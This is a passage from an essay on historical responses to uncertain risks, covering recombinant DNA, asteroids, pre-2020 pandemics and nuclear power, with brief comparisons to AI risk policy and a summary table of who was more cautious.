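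They did all this with very little evidence. Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the conference had few data. Some scientists were sure the research risked disaster, while others were just as sure it was harmless. Every laboratory still observed the halt. James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, signed the call for a halt but later described the call as "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations.

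Nobody seems to have polled the public about recombinant DNA in 1974 or 1975. According to Berg, people learned of the danger suddenly, and from the scientists themselves. Opposition then grew quickly, and by 1977 legislators wanted to control the research and some activists wanted to ban it. Berg told a senator that the affair had become "nightmarish and disastrous". The scientists were at first more cautious than the public, but within a few years part of the public had become more cautious than the scientists.

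Of the five cases, this one best supports Grace's idea that concern can build through conversation. Berg planned to do the experiment but decided against it after talking to other people. This is only one man's decision, but it lets us compare the same person before and after contact with others. The halt also restrained scientists who thought it unnecessary, so they acted more cautiously as part of a group than they would have alone.

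Fear wasn't the participants' only motive, since Berg says they also didn't want other people to write the rules for their research. They gave up only some experiments, for about seven months. The danger they feared has not appeared in hundreds of millions of experiments since, so they may have been too cautious, although nobody could have known that in 1974.

Grace noted in her 2015 study that leading molecular biologists started the halt themselves, while AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce AI risk. This important difference has since narrowed, because AI companies have publicly called for a slowdown. But those companies compete for enormous sums of money, whereas Berg's colleagues mostly competed for discoveries.

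### Asteroids

An asteroid more than a kilometre wide could disrupt the global climate, but one hits only about once in several hundred thousand years. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids of that size within ten years, and it reached that goal a few years late. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but it had found fewer than half by that deadline.

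NASA's budget for planetary defence grew from a few million dollars a year in the 2000s to the low hundreds of millions by the mid-2020s, which is still less than a dollar a year per American.

People have given much less by choice. The B612 Foundation, a nonprofit, tried to raise about $450 million in donations for a space telescope to look for dangerous asteroids. It raised only a small fraction of that and gave up. NASA is now paying more than $1 billion for a telescope with the same purpose.

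In a 2018 Pew poll, however, 62% of Americans said that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, and only 13% said the same of returning astronauts to the Moon, on which NASA spends many times as much. The poll didn't mention costs and asked about asteroids only alongside NASA's other work, so it doesn't show how much people would pay. Still, the response to asteroids resembles the response to climate change in Europe, where governments do more than people do voluntarily but less than people say they want. By Chevalier's estimate, spending on asteroids is also far below the personal-safety baseline.

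### Pandemics before 2020

Scientists were certain there would be another pandemic but didn't know when. In 1976, after a new swine flu killed an American soldier, the US government offered everyone a free vaccine. About 45 million people, a fifth of the population, took it before the government stopped the programme because some of them had developed a paralysing nerve disorder. The pandemic never came. In 2009 a different swine flu did spread around the world, and the government ordered well over 150 million doses of vaccine, but only about a quarter of Americans took it. Both times, the government was more cautious than most individuals.

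The response was much less consistent between outbreaks. In 2005, with bird flu in the news, President Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic, and Congress approved most of it. But the main federal grants to states for public health emergencies fell by more than a quarter between 2003 and 2019, even before adjusting for inflation. The government also failed to replace most of the masks it had handed out from the national stockpile in 2009. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a group of experts convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned that a respiratory pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people and that the world wasn't ready.

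Public attention also rose and then faded. In November 2014, 17% of Americans told Gallup that Ebola was the country's most urgent health problem, although only a handful of people had caught it there. A year later, hardly anyone gave that answer.

Governments prepared too little for pandemics. Bush's request was about 0.05% of that year's GDP, and the response to Covid-19 later cost Americans nearly 4%. But few households were preparing for a pandemic either, so the shortfall is not good evidence that governments did less than individuals would have.

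### Nuclear power

With nuclear power, critics more often accuse governments of overreacting. Our World in Data estimates that nuclear power has caused about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, compared with about 25 for coal. Yet Germany shut eight reactors soon after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and closed its last three in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the early closures cost the country billions of euros a year, mainly through deaths from air pollution, because coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity.

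One counterargument is that nuclear power has killed few people partly because governments regulate it so strictly. An average over past years is also a poor guide to the worst accident that could happen, and it leaves out the cost of evacuating a region. These are good reasons for strict rules, but weaker reasons for closing a working reactor and burning coal instead.

The public shared this caution. In 1987 the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that students and members of the League of Women Voters each ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. In 1978, before the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a nuclear plant their government had already built. The ballot was secret, so voters could act on their fears without others seeing how they voted.

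Governments can also keep cautious rules, made when people were frightened, after the public has changed its mind. In 2011, most Germans supported leaving nuclear power, but 59% opposed it when the last reactors closed.

### What the cases have in common

| Danger | What people knew when institutions acted | What the public thought or did | Who was more cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC sprays, 1974–78 | A prediction from chemistry | Bought fewer CFC sprays | The public first, then the government |
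| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Ozone was thinning, cause not proven | Fewer than half seriously concerned | Governments |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Almost nothing | No polls; opposition came later | Scientists |
| Asteroids, since 1998 | Rough odds of an impact | Gave little, but told pollsters it mattered | The government in actions, the public in words |
| Pandemics before 2020 | One would come, date unknown | Worried during outbreaks, then lost interest | Governments, but inconsistently |
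| Nuclear power, since the 1970s | Few deaths, but a small chance of a terrible accident | Feared it more than experts did | Often the public |

Institutions led in most of these cases, but people are more likely to remember a danger if somebody acted on it or if it led to disaster. Suppose a society faces 100 uncertain dangers, acts early on 20 and ignores 80, and five of the ignored ones end in disaster. If historians write about only the 20 early responses and the five disasters, the society will seem to have acted early on 80% of the dangers it faced, when it actually did so on 20%.

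A different choice of cases can make societies look less cautious. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) largely covers dangers, such as asbestos, that governments neglected for decades after the first warnings. Grace chose ozone and recombinant DNA as examples of caution without a fire alarm, so they can show that such caution happens but not how often. To find out how often, researchers would have to list every serious warning from a given year, such as 1975, regardless of what happened later, and trace the response to each.

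Several of the responses were also cheap. Andersen and colleagues report that the alternatives to CFCs in sprays were so much less expensive that Mexico's industry led its own switch. Nobody expects to replace fossil fuels or stop developing advanced AI so easily. Germany's nuclear closures were costly, but they followed a disaster that was shown live on television.

The cases are better evidence about institutions than about how people affect each other. NASA can employ astronomers to look for asteroids even if every conversation about asteroids makes people calmer. Its asteroid searches show that an institution can be more careful than the average person, but not that people become more careful around others. Only Berg's change of mind is a direct test of that, and he was an expert talking to other experts about an experiment he could decide not to do.
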